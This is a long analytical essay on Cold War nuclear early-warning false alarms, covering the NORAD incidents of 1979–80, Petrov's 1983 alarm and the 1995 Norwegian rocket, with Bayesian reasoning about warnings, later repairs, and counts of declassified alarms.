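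The command posts' displays differed in June 1980 partly by luck, because the fault corrupted their messages differently. In November 1979 all the posts displayed the same attack, which Wright points out made a local glitch seem unlikely. But the displays all drew on NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

### What people believed

Any competent officer at SAC or the Pentagon could have noticed that the sensors had detected no attack, but Petrov's reasons depended much more on him personally. Besides the small number of missiles and his doubts about Oko, Chatham House lists his assumption that an American attack would not come from only one base. A colleague with different training might have assumed something else.

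The effect of political tension is harder to assess. Wright thinks that officers were sceptical in 1979 partly because tension was low, while the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult. By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were worse, yet officers still rejected the warnings within minutes. The sensor data probably mattered more than political tension, though June 1980 was not a crisis in which anyone expected missiles.

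The 1995 alarm happened when tension was low. The United States and Russia had stopped aiming their missiles at each other in May 1994, under an agreement between them. Even so, the warning about the Norwegian rocket may have gone further up the chain of command than Petrov's, which came in one of the tensest months of the Cold War.

### How much should a warning change the odds?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It starts from a prior, which here is the probability of an attack before the warning arrives. In terms of odds, the rule is:

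*odds of attack after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if there is an attack ÷ chance of the warning if there is none)*

NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute windows, so at 2.5 false transmissions a year, the chance of one in any given window is about 4.8 in 100,000. If a real attack always produces a warning, the ratio in the formula is 1 divided by 0.000048, or about 21,000, and a warning multiplies the odds of an attack by that amount.

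Whether that is enough to make an attack likely depends on how likely one was before the warning. Suppose that in quiet times the chance of an attack in a given ten minutes is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack every 190 years. A warning raises the chance to only about 0.2 percent, so the warning is almost certainly false. If a crisis has already raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, the same warning raises it to about 95 percent.

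Now suppose that a second sensor, which misses 1 percent of attacks and never gives false alarms, detects nothing. This result is certain if there is no attack and has a 1 percent chance if there is one, so it divides the odds of an attack by 100. In the crisis, the probability of an attack falls from 95 percent to about 17 percent.

| Illustrative prior for a ten-minute window | After the warning | If a second sensor is silent |
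|---|---|---|
| Quiet times: 1 in 10 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Milder crisis: 1 in 100,000 | 17% | 0.2% |
| Extreme crisis: 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 17% |

These priors are illustrative, and nobody has the data to measure them. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes such probabilities as potentially "fuzzy" because there may be so little evidence for estimating them. The highest prior is extreme, and could describe the worst hour of a crisis but hardly a whole crisis. If it held for a whole day, the chance of an attack that day would be 13 percent. Over 13 days, the usual length given for the Cuban missile crisis, the chance would be 85 percent.

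The false-alarm rate is also a rough estimate, because NORAD kept no records of these malfunctions before June 1980 and most of them probably looked nothing like a mass attack. If only one in ten did, the chance that a warning in quiet times signalled a real attack would be 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

Faults also cluster in time. NORAD's computer produced three false warnings in ten days in 1980, or about 2 for every 1,000 ten-minute windows. At that rate, the chance that a warning in the extreme crisis meant a real attack would be 32 percent instead of 95. An officer is therefore right to distrust a machine that has just failed. Petrov's suspicion of Oko likewise made its warning less convincing, though there is no public figure for how often Oko reported false launches.

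By the same calculation, people could still recognise a real attack in peacetime if a second, independent system also detected it. Suppose the satellites give one false alarm a year, at times unrelated to the computer faults. If they report launches in the same ten minutes as the computer warning, the chance of an attack in quiet times rises from 0.2 percent to about 99 percent.

### When tension counts as evidence

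NORAD used a crude rule to combine evidence of an attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's description of it. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which was what analysts knew from other sources about the chance of an attack. Positive indications from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence could already be positive, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough to justify that confidence.

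Treating tension as evidence is right in principle, because tension raises the prior probability of an attack. But NORAD's formula would give the same high confidence in a milder crisis, where the warning implies a 17 percent chance of a real attack, as in an extreme one, where it implies a 95 percent chance. The most useful cue in both American alarms was that working sensors detected nothing, but Blair doesn't mention the formula lowering confidence in that case.

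According to Blair, NORAD worried about sabotage and jamming, and in a crisis it would treat an unexplained sensor outage as evidence of an attack. This made some sense, because an attacker would want to disable the sensors. But it meant that an ordinary breakdown during a crisis could have helped to confirm a false alarm.

### Checklists and judgment

Duty officers worked through checklists when a warning arrived. Hart and Goldwater thought the checklists would be very useful in a real attack, when officers would be under too much pressure to invent a procedure. But they doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario, and they asked, without answering, whether training gave the controllers a proper balance between the checklist and "sound judgment".

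Podvig argues in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that the officers deferred too readily to their checklists. They had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He sees no good reason for any of the conferences on 3 and 6 June, and suggests that a checklist option like "I don't trust this thing" might have helped. He also doubts that judgment is a separate safeguard, because if planners assume that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, that assumption shapes both the procedures they write and the way officers interpret a strange display.

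His criticism of the lower-level conferences seems too harsh. They were the normal way for the command posts to compare their data, and disagreement between the posts was one of the reasons officers gave for rejecting the warning. His criticism of the threat assessment conference of 3 June is stronger, because that conference began after NORAD had already called the data false.

Petrov is the usual example of someone who put judgment before procedure. Blair, who met him several times, believed that nobody had trained Petrov to respond to warnings "by checking boxes", according to Chatham House. But Oko's software had its own checklist, and the target had passed every check. More checks of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have relied on the same satellite data.

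A good checklist can preserve good judgment that someone exercised earlier. Asking which sensor had detected the missiles would have shown that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false, and the Joint Chiefs introduced a similar check after the June 1980 incidents. It would have helped Petrov much less, because a satellite had detected something.

### If the attack had been real

An officer who has learned to reject false alarms may also reject a real one. Brown told Carter he was determined that "repeated false alarms" should not have this effect. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack "if it were preceded by stray and erroneous data". Podvig compares their scenario to a cyberattack in which an enemy feeds false data into the system to confuse its operators.

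Such an enemy could benefit because, in the calculation, three false alarms in ten days cut the chance that the next warning in the extreme crisis was real from 95 percent to 32 percent. The best protection is to distrust only the part of the system that has failed. On 6 June, officers had good reason to doubt NORAD's messages but not the satellites. If the satellites had also reported launches, the chance of an attack would have risen to almost 100 percent.

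But waiting for confirmation leaves less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which applies Bayesian methods to intelligence warning, notes that the timing of a warning has to balance the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one, and allow for the time response plans need.

Different responses need different levels of certainty. Starting bomber engines does little harm, so it can make sense even when the chance of a real attack is 0.2 percent. Hart and Goldwater called SAC's decision to start them on 3 June prudent. Firing ICBMs is irreversible, and a president who fired them when 95 percent sure of an attack would start a nuclear war by mistake one time in twenty.

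The harm from wrongly dismissing an attack also depends on what would survive it. By Wright's count in 2015, the United States would still have 1,050 warheads on submarines if Russia destroyed all 450 American ICBMs. His figures cover only weapons, but a government that ignored a real warning could also lose its leaders, command posts and any bombers still on the ground. The risk of those losses is a good reason to move people and aircraft early, but a much weaker reason to fire missiles early.

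### Five missiles as a rule

Podvig writes that a human operator "won't really help you" unless they can conclude, as Petrov did, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

Petrov's reasoning is unreliable as a general rule. An officer who judged warnings only by the size of the apparent attack would have been right to dismiss those of 1983 and 1995, the latter caused by a single rocket, but would have believed those of 1979 and June 1980. Even in 1983 the rule worked partly by luck, because the false alarm showed only a few missiles. Forden thinks that if it had shown hundreds, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake.

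A small number of missiles is evidence against an attack only if real attacks rarely start small. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, and false alarms always look this small. In the extreme crisis, a count of five would then reduce the chance of an attack from 95 percent to 17 percent, the same drop that the silent sensor produced. But if half of all attacks began with so few missiles, the chance would fall only to 91 percent.

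An attacker who knew about the rule could exploit it by deliberately starting with a small strike. A few warheads could hit command posts or blind the radars while officers were still dismissing the warning, and the main force could follow. Some Russian officers reportedly feared this in 1995.

Anyone following the rule would also dismiss the warning of a small accidental or unauthorised launch, and the warheads would land. Even then, dismissing the warning might do less harm if believing it meant answering an accident with full-scale war.

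The small number of missiles gave Petrov more reason to wait than to be certain that the warning was false. If the five missiles had been the start of a larger attack, Oko should have reported more launches within minutes, so each minute without another report made an attack less likely. Waiting would have been riskier with submarine-launched missiles, because they would have arrived sooner and Oko could not detect them.

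## What was changed after the alarms, and did the changes work?

After each alarm, engineers or diplomats tried to prevent the same false warning from happening again. NORAD's repairs are the best documented, because Congress received two reports on them within a year. Historians studying the Soviet repairs have to rely on satellite orbits and a few memoirs.

### A separate computer

After November 1979, NORAD got the isolated test computer it had earlier been refused for lack of funds. Hart and Goldwater found that the necessary approvals, which normally took 12 to 18 months, came through in less than two. Programmers could now simulate a mass Soviet raid on equivalent machines with no physical or electrical link to Cheyenne Mountain. This was a good repair for a fault nobody could explain, because it closed every route from a software test to the live screens, including the one investigators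 had failed to find.

It would not have stopped the two leaks of test data in March 1980, which came from a radar and a satellite ground station outside the mountain. GAO wrote that false alerts like the one in November should not recur. That is fair if GAO meant alerts caused by software tests on NORAD's own computers, but engineers still had to test sensors on the network that would report a real attack.

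### Repairing the message

NORAD's line check caused trouble in June 1980 because it used the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts. NORAD replaced it with an ordinary communications test message that had no space for a missile count. A bad chip could still garble the new message, but could not turn it into a report of 200 missiles. However, the new message showed only that the line was working, while the old check had also tested the format of a real warning.

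Real warnings still needed protection from errors, so NORAD added two standard ways to detect them. The simpler one, parity, adds a bit that records whether the number of 1s in the data is odd or even. A parity bit for each digit would catch the one-bit error that turns a 0 into a 2 but miss the two-bit errors that turn it into a 6 or a 9.

The second method, a cyclic redundancy check, catches most of the errors that parity misses. The sending computer treats the message as one long number, divides it by an agreed number and sends the remainder along with the message. The receiving computer repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. If the divisor were 7, a count of 0 would leave no remainder, 200 would leave 4, and 9,000 would leave 5. Real systems use a binary version of this division and a much larger divisor. With a 16-bit remainder, a common size, about one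 random error in 65,000 goes undetected.

Hart and Goldwater described NORAD's version of this check as "end-to-end". NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation and compared the result with the original data. Together, the check and the programs should have caught a faulty multiplexer.

NORAD's command post also got a display of what it was sending to everyone else. On 3 June, NORAD turned off its output about 18 minutes after false missiles first appeared on SAC's screens. With the new display, NORAD's officers could have seen the false missiles too and turned off the output much sooner.

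An alarm now sounded at NORAD whenever a real warning message went out. By May 1981, according to GAO, NORAD's commander released all outgoing warnings himself. His control over their release could have stopped the false warnings of November 1979, when the computers automatically distributed a simulated attack. It also added another human step to a process that might have only 15 minutes before the first warheads landed.

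SAC's duty officer had been required to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack. After the change, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors "under most conditions". This would probably have kept the crews in their barracks on 3 June, because SAC's direct data showed no submarine-launched missiles. Hart and Goldwater did not say which conditions were exempt. A crisis would be the obvious one, but a needless alert would be most dangerous then.

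### What the auditors found

In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, his testimony to a House subcommittee as head of GAO, Bowsher (1985) blamed the alarms on a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures, and put the cost of fixing both at more than $16 million. Comparing the two prices is a little misleading, since the $16 million paid for the test facility, which NORAD built in response to the November alarm rather than the chip failure.

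Bowsher said NORAD had dealt with the deficiencies behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but that "false events have not stopped". He did not say how many later events there were or how serious they were. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, writing in the early 1990s, also found that warning failures had continued after 1980, but without setting off any alert measures. If both men were right, the repairs did more to prevent reactions to false warnings than to prevent the warnings.

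Brown had told Carter in July 1980 to be prepared for "another, unrelated malfunction" that might someday produce another false alert.

The audit also found a problem that the June repairs had not addressed. NORAD and the other three command posts used different computers and software, and could reach different assessments from the same data. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. Some variety in software is useful, because a bug in one program is unlikely to appear in another. But officers had rejected the June warnings partly because the command posts disagreed, and disagreement is poor evidence of a fault if the posts also disagree when everything is working.

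The old 427M computers were still in service. In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs had lifted the requirement that NORAD use standard military computers, and the Pentagon had promised replacements by 1987. By the time Bowsher testified, the replacements had been delayed until 1992 at the earliest. He complained that the solutions "always seem to be a few years away".

The replacement systems were still a few years away when GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) examined the program. The Air Force had told Congress that it would cost $1.58 billion and be fully operational by 1996. GAO expected the cost to pass $1.9 billion, partly because the Air Force had left out the cost of testing and maintaining the early parts of the system. Much like the machines it was meant to help replace, one new subsystem had a processor too small for its work.

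The most worrying finding for false alarms was that no single organisation was responsible for making the subsystems work together. The Air Force had found 11 new problems with how they worked together in the previous year. The failures of November 1979 and June 1980 had both occurred at connections between parts, so a new system with better computers could fail in the same places if nobody was in charge of the connections.

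### A second viewing angle

In 1984 the Soviet Union added a backup satellite that watched the American missile fields from a stationary orbit over the Atlantic. Forden and colleagues argued that at least one of the two views, from the backup or from the existing satellites, would then always be free of reflected sunlight.

The satellite, Cosmos-1546, is weak evidence for the theory that clouds caused the 1983 alarm, because the Soviet Union had planned it before the alarm happened. According to Podvig's 2002 history, the satellite reached its position in May 1984, but the Soviet Union had registered that position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and originally planned to start operations there in 1982. The false alarm may still have sped up the launch.

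The second satellite's view could still have helped Petrov. If the software had required both satellites to detect a launch before reporting it, it would have filtered out the false launches, but also any real launch that one satellite missed. Without that requirement, Petrov would have had one satellite reporting missiles and another reporting none, which is still better evidence than he had in 1983.

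Much less is public about the software. Forden and his co-authors wrote that later changes to the hardware and software filtered out these rare events. But nobody has published how often Oko gave false alarms before or after the changes, so we can't tell how well they worked.

The satellites also needed constant replacement. Oko ran at or near full strength until 1996, when the stationary satellite stopped manoeuvring. Its successor failed in March 1999, and for almost five hours a day no Russian satellite could detect an American launch. Russia closed that gap in December, but in May 2001 a fire at Serpukhov-15 cut contact with all four remaining satellites. Russia launched a new stationary satellite that August.

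Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. In 2000, Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, warned that the breakdown of Russia's warning networks was raising the risk of accidental nuclear war. Two years later, writing alone, Podvig thought an increase in risk very unlikely, because Russian commanders had never relied heavily on the system and it could still detect a massive attack. His argument is strongest for a satellite that stops working, since it can't raise a false alarm. But it also can't be used to check a false report from another satellite. Forden (2008) was still concerned about this, and wrote that reflections from clouds could cause trouble if Russia did not keep enough satellites in both kinds of orbit.

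Russia has since replaced Oko with a newer system. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's page *Early warning* lists four satellites that may have been working in January 2026. Four should cover all likely launch areas, but reliable detection would probably require ten, some of them in geosynchronous orbits. In the project's *Blog archive*, a post from December 2025 is headed "not in good shape", and another from four days later says the satellites "may not be dead yet".

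### Launch notices and shared data

Norway changed its notification procedure after the 1995 alarm, according to Podvig's 2025 paper. This was the most direct fix. Russia responded calmly to the Norwegian launch of 1999, which suggests that the change worked, though a single launch is weak evidence.

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of test launches of ICBMs and SLBMs. That agreement was in force in 1995 but made no difference, because the rocket was neither kind of missile and Norway was not a party. In September 1998, after the alarm, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced a broader plan to share warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to set up a joint centre. One aim, according to the American Presidency Project's *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000),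 was to "minimize the consequences of a false missile attack warning".

Such a centre could have helped a great deal in 1995. American satellites would probably have detected the rocket leaving Andøya, which was below the Russian radar's horizon. An American officer in the same room could have told his Russian colleague that it came from a research range, not a submarine. But the reassurance would have come from the country the Russians suspected of attacking them. It might have been convincing in January 1995, when relations were good, but much less so in a crisis.

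American and Russian officers briefly worked together in this way at a temporary joint centre over the New Year of 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the centre operated successfully. The permanent centre was meant to build on it and also to store advance notices of missile and space launches, but there is no public sign that it ever opened.

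By 2026 the two countries were again relying on the 1988 agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons, had also required advance notice of test launches, but Russia stopped exchanging information under it in 2023. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, promised to continue giving notices under the 1988 agreement but would not say whether it covered all the same tests, according to the Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*. New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

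A month later the United States tested a Minuteman III from California. The Serbian broadcaster B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) reports that Ryabkov, when asked whether Washington had given notice, replied that the 1988 agreement "is working". According to the headline, Moscow confirmed the notice, but his quoted answer only implies it. Even if the agreement is working, it would not cover another research rocket from Norway.

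### Normal accidents

These repairs raise the question of whether fixing one fault after another can make a warning system safe. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will always have serious accidents because of how they are built. In what he called a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that there is little chance to intervene. When a system is both, small faults will sometimes combine, and the effects can spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by adding more parts that can interact.

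NORAD's line check is a good example of this last point. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig calls it a "clever feature" that introduced a new point of failure. NORAD was also not alone in mistaking a simulation for an attack. The Soviet military, which had different equipment and procedures, made much the same mistake within two years of NORAD's. In January 1978, a Soviet radar unit ran its computer in training mode during an official's visit, and a false report of a Chinese attack reached the General Staff.

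The system's tight coupling is less obvious. False missiles on SAC's screen could send crews running to their bombers within two minutes, but an ICBM launch still needed several more human decisions. Several of the June repairs loosened the coupling further by requiring someone to check a warning before acting on it. Launch on warning tightens the coupling because it leaves less time for such checks. Blair thought that adopting it in the late 1970s had weakened the older safeguards.

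Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that defence officials blamed the alarms on a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape because they were reluctant to admit they had designed parts of the command system badly. He thought they had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof" and so learned too little from its failures.

There is good evidence for this charge. Hartinger assured the Air Force on 14 March 1980 that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of November, only eight days after test data had leaked into the warning system for the second time that month. Hart and Goldwater's appendix lists eight completed engineering studies, all about equipment or error checks, including four on tarnish on the chip. A study of how people worked with the displays was still in progress.

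But the charge does not fit everything officials said and did. The Pentagon publicly blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip. NORAD changed that design, along with its displays and procedures, when it could have replaced only the chip. Sagan's criticism is more convincing about the larger arrangements that nobody repaired, such as the divided management that GAO was still complaining about in 1991.

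The main reply to Perrow came from Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They argued that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents because their leaders put safety first and they have backups for people and equipment, train constantly, and learn from mistakes. Hart and Goldwater, who were not part of this school, defended the warning system in similar terms. They wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly" because people had corrected the machines' errors. They also wanted the command that judged whether an attack was under way to remain separate from the one that would respond.

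NORAD learned some things. It sent up ten fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980. But SAC's crews started their engines twice in June 1980 when, by Brown's account, they had not started them at all in November 1979.

The case for layers of human checks also depends on how independent the checks are. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), Podvig counts at least three levels of command above Petrov's centre that would have assessed the alarm, and is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. If each of three levels had a one in ten chance of believing a false alarm, all three would believe it about one time in a thousand if they judged independently, but closer to one time in ten if they all trusted the same computer.

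Extra people make a system safer only if any one of them can stop an action, and more dangerous if any one of them can start it. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig's 2025 paper, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. One put its unit on alert, while the rest recognised the mistake. On 3 June 1980, Pacific Command launched its airborne command post while the president's stayed on the ground. Both cases show how a system can react to a false warning that most of the people in it have rejected, although neither action could have started a war by itself.

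The absence of an accidental nuclear war does not settle whether the changes worked. No false alarm has led to a launch in the 46 years since June 1980. If the risk of such a launch were 10 percent a year, the chance of going 46 years without one would be less than 1 percent, so a risk that high is very unlikely. But the chance would be 63 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and 95 percent at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, so the record is too short to distinguish between those two levels of risk. Records of smaller failures would be more informative, but most of them are secret. Podvig writes that the Soviet and Russian forces may have learned some lessons, but that outsiders do not know whether they did.

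## How many false alarms were there, and how many are still secret?

No country has published a full count of its false alarms. The closest available figure is the number of conference calls that American officers held about unusual signals. In 1979, according to Hart and Goldwater, they held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. Over those 18 months, four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

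Together that makes 3,850 missile display conferences, or about seven a day. Very few of them had anything to do with a false alarm.

### What the counts measure

Hart and Goldwater found that all 3,703 routine conferences were held because either a sensor had detected something physical or technicians had moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd data. Often the sensor had detected a real missile on a test flight, and a correct report of a Soviet test is not a false alarm. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes what happened after a foreign launch. The Pentagon started the conference while NORAD's command director checked with the sensor sites, and he quickly told everyone whether the missile threatened North America.

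The 147 conferences on possible threats are closer to what most people would call alarms, but some were held because of real launches whose destination was not yet clear.

Computer and communications faults did not always lead to a conference. Podvig noted in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that nobody convened one on 28 May 1980, when a display showed 9,000 missiles. All the conference totals therefore omit the largest false missile count on the public record.

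*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by an American naval officer, gives figures for a longer period, which she obtained from NORAD. Her totals for 1979 match the senators'.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
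| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in these years. Earlier researchers, Sennott and Crissey, had counted every such conference as a false alarm and used the numbers to model the risk of accidental war. By their definition, there were 999 false alarms in seven years. Marsh objected that the number had risen because the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference, and NORAD had more sensitive sensors, which operators had to keep testing and calibrating.

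The last column, by contrast, falls from two a year to none. This was probably not luck, because if threat assessment conferences had kept occurring at random at two a year, the chance of three years without one would have been about 1 in 400. But the drop doesn't prove that the equipment had improved, because the rules had changed here too. NORAD's talking points of July 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*, record that officials had redefined the emergency conferences after the June alarms. Marsh wrote that NORAD's commander would now probably stop the process if the sensor site could not confirm a launch.

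She also wrote that there had been no false alarms since 1980. GAO said the year she wrote this that false events had continued, but both statements can be true if Marsh counted only warnings that reached a threat assessment conference. No yearly figures after 1983 appear to be public, so nobody outside the military can check how either trend continued.

### A falling rocket

On 3 October 1979, five weeks before the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command center connected William Odom to a threat assessment conference. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a top-secret memo to Brzezinski, Odom (1979) called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that were left.

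The radar had detected a real object, a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. To tell missiles from satellites, a warning radar measures an object's position and speed, and a computer extends its path forwards and backwards. The object is a missile if the path meets the ground at both ends, and a satellite if the path stays above the ground. A rocket body on its last orbits is close to the dividing line, so a small error can make the computer mistake it for a missile and calculate a launch point and an impact point.

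NORAD's "high confidence" may therefore have been accurate if it referred to the system and not to the threat. At Mount Hebo, the radar may have been working properly while its computer misjudged what it was tracking. In their account of the test-data leaks of March 1980, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed NORAD's confidence in the system separately from its assessment of the threat, a distinction that someone who has just woken up could easily miss.

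Odom thought the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a NUCFLASH conference, a call held for incidents such as an accidental or unexplained missile launch. That would have brought in Brzezinski, Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

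It is unclear where the missile was supposed to land. Odom put the impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast, but the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) places the supposed launch, rather than the impact, off Oregon. If Odom's version is right, an impact in the open sea was a good reason to doubt that this was an attack, but he did not mention anyone saying so.

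### A Soviet exercise

The conference of 15 March 1980 followed the Soviet training launches from the Kuril Islands. Early in a missile's flight, sensors can establish only a "fan" of places where it might land, which narrows as tracking continues. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the fan of one of the two missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference began at 9:32 p.m. on 14 March, Washington time, and ended five minutes later, when officers had established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Hart and Goldwater counted four missiles rather than two, perhaps because Odom was describing only the tracks that officers discussed on the call.

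SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference started, and the president's airborne command post began rolling just as the conference started. Odom thought the officers might have managed without the conference, but he considered it prudent based on what he heard on the line.

It is debatable whether this was a false alarm. Marsh treated all six threat assessment conferences in NORAD's figures as false alarms, and wrote that in each case the sensor site had no indication of a launch. The claim about sensor sites cannot be right for these two conferences, because the Mount Hebo site itself produced the false report in one and the Soviet missiles in the other were real.

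NORAD's total may also be too low. NORAD lists two threat assessment conferences for 1978, but on 21 June Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski about a seven-minute conference and called it the "third such Threat Assessment Call this year". NORAD had traced the alarm to a computer mistake in PARCS, a radar system in North Dakota. Odom wrote that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence. If its report had been true, the satellites and the Arctic radars would all have missed the missiles first.

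According to Odom's 1979 memo, PARCS also reported a track with "high confidence" a few weeks before the Mount Hebo alarm, and this too was a falling space object. Hart and Goldwater's list doesn't include a conference for it. Officers may have dealt with it at a lower level, or the list may be incomplete.

### How the record grew

The alarms became public at very different speeds, and in several cases a bare mention came decades before any detail.

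| Event | First public | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **21 June 1978**, computer mistake in PARCS | 1985 at the latest, but only within a yearly total | Odom's memo, declassified in 2013 |
| **3 October 1979**, Mount Hebo | October 1980, in one sentence by Hart and Goldwater | Odom's memo, declassified in 2013 |
| **9 November 1979**, simulated attack | Within two days, in the press | Government documents, from 2012 |
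| **5 and 6 March 1980**, test data sent as real | Unclear. Not in Hart and Goldwater's report | Papers of the Joint Chiefs, since declassified |
| **15 March 1980**, Soviet exercise | October 1980, in two sentences by Hart and Goldwater | Odom's memo, published in 2024 |
| **28 May 1980**, first chip alarm | 2012 | Talking points with more detail, also 2012 |
| **3 June 1980**, second chip alarm | Within three days, in the press | Government documents, from 2012 |
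| **6 June 1980**, third chip alarm | Within two weeks, in the press | Government documents, from 2012 |
| **26 September 1983**, Petrov's alarm | 1993, through Votintsev | Interviews and memoirs. No official report |
| **25 January 1995**, Norwegian rocket | The next day, through Yeltsin | Interviews. No official details |

The alarm of 28 May became public when the National Security Archive published Brown's memo to Carter of 7 June 1980. The Archive complained that Pentagon reviewers had "massively and overzealously" cut the text, so the first readers learned little more than that a third alarm had taken place. The State Department's Office of the Historian (2024) released Odom's account of the Soviet exercise in March 2024, in its volume of documents on Carter's national security policy.

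Even records of a well-known alarm can be hard to get. Newspapers reported the false alarm of 3 June 1980 within days. The Black Vault, which published the released documents as *False Nuclear Attack Warning*, asked several agencies for their files on it. Most denied that any existed. The National Archives eventually sent 38 pages in two batches, the first after nearly two years.

### The night-time call to Brzezinski

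Gates's story of Odom's night-time calls to Brzezinski is the best known from these years, but its date is one of the hardest to establish. In his 1996 memoir, Gates put the first call at three in the morning and blamed the alarm on exercise tapes in a computer, which suggests 9 November 1979. The National Security Archive gave that date in 2012. By 2019, UPI had attached the hour to that date as well, reporting that NORAD's analysts saw the missiles at 3 a.m. on 9 November.

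*Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (IPS, 2019), by Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, also dated the call to November. In March 2020, after the Archive had published more documents, Kimball changed the date to 3 June 1980. He did not change the cause, so the essay now attributes the June alarm to the simulation software that had produced the November one.

There are good reasons to doubt the November date. An early press report summarised by NTI said that the alarm happened in the "morning", which is an unusual but possible way to describe three o'clock. Carter's reaction is better evidence. Brown sent him a report about the alarm almost two weeks after the event, and according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on it that this was "a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately". If Brzezinski had come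 within a minute of waking Carter to recommend nuclear retaliation, he would probably have told him long before then.

The June date fits the hour of the call, since the threat assessment conference that night began at 2:49 a.m. But by then NORAD had judged the data false. If Odom first heard of the alarm through that conference, he had little reason to tell Brzezinski that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive quotes Odom as saying of that night, "I monitored the call last night". If he wrote this to Brzezinski, the wording is strange for someone who had woken him that night to report a nuclear attack.

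The Mount Hebo conference also partly matches the story, since it took place in the small hours and Odom was counting the minutes until impact. But the radar had reported only one missile, and his memo implies that he had not put Brzezinski on the line.

The story may combine several alarms. Brzezinski told it to Gates, who published it at least 16 years after the events, and either man could have confused the alarms, combining the tape from November with the hour and the numbers from June. A log of Brzezinski's telephone calls might settle the matter, if one survives. The documents released so far confirm that Odom took part in frightening calls at night, but not that Brzezinski nearly phoned the president.

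### Reasons to expect more

Gaps in NORAD's records are the strongest reason to think the public list is too short. NORAD did not log computer and communications faults before June 1980, so its figure of two or three a year was an estimate from memory. Podvig also pointed out that nobody has explained who decided which faults were only random failures, or how they decided. The 28 May alarm might have been classed as a random failure if the same fault had not returned six days later.

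Almost nothing is publicly known about false alarms before 1978. The National Security Archive writes that false warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, and that hardly anyone knew about them for many years. It adds that whether anything significant happened in the years after the crisis "remains to be learned".

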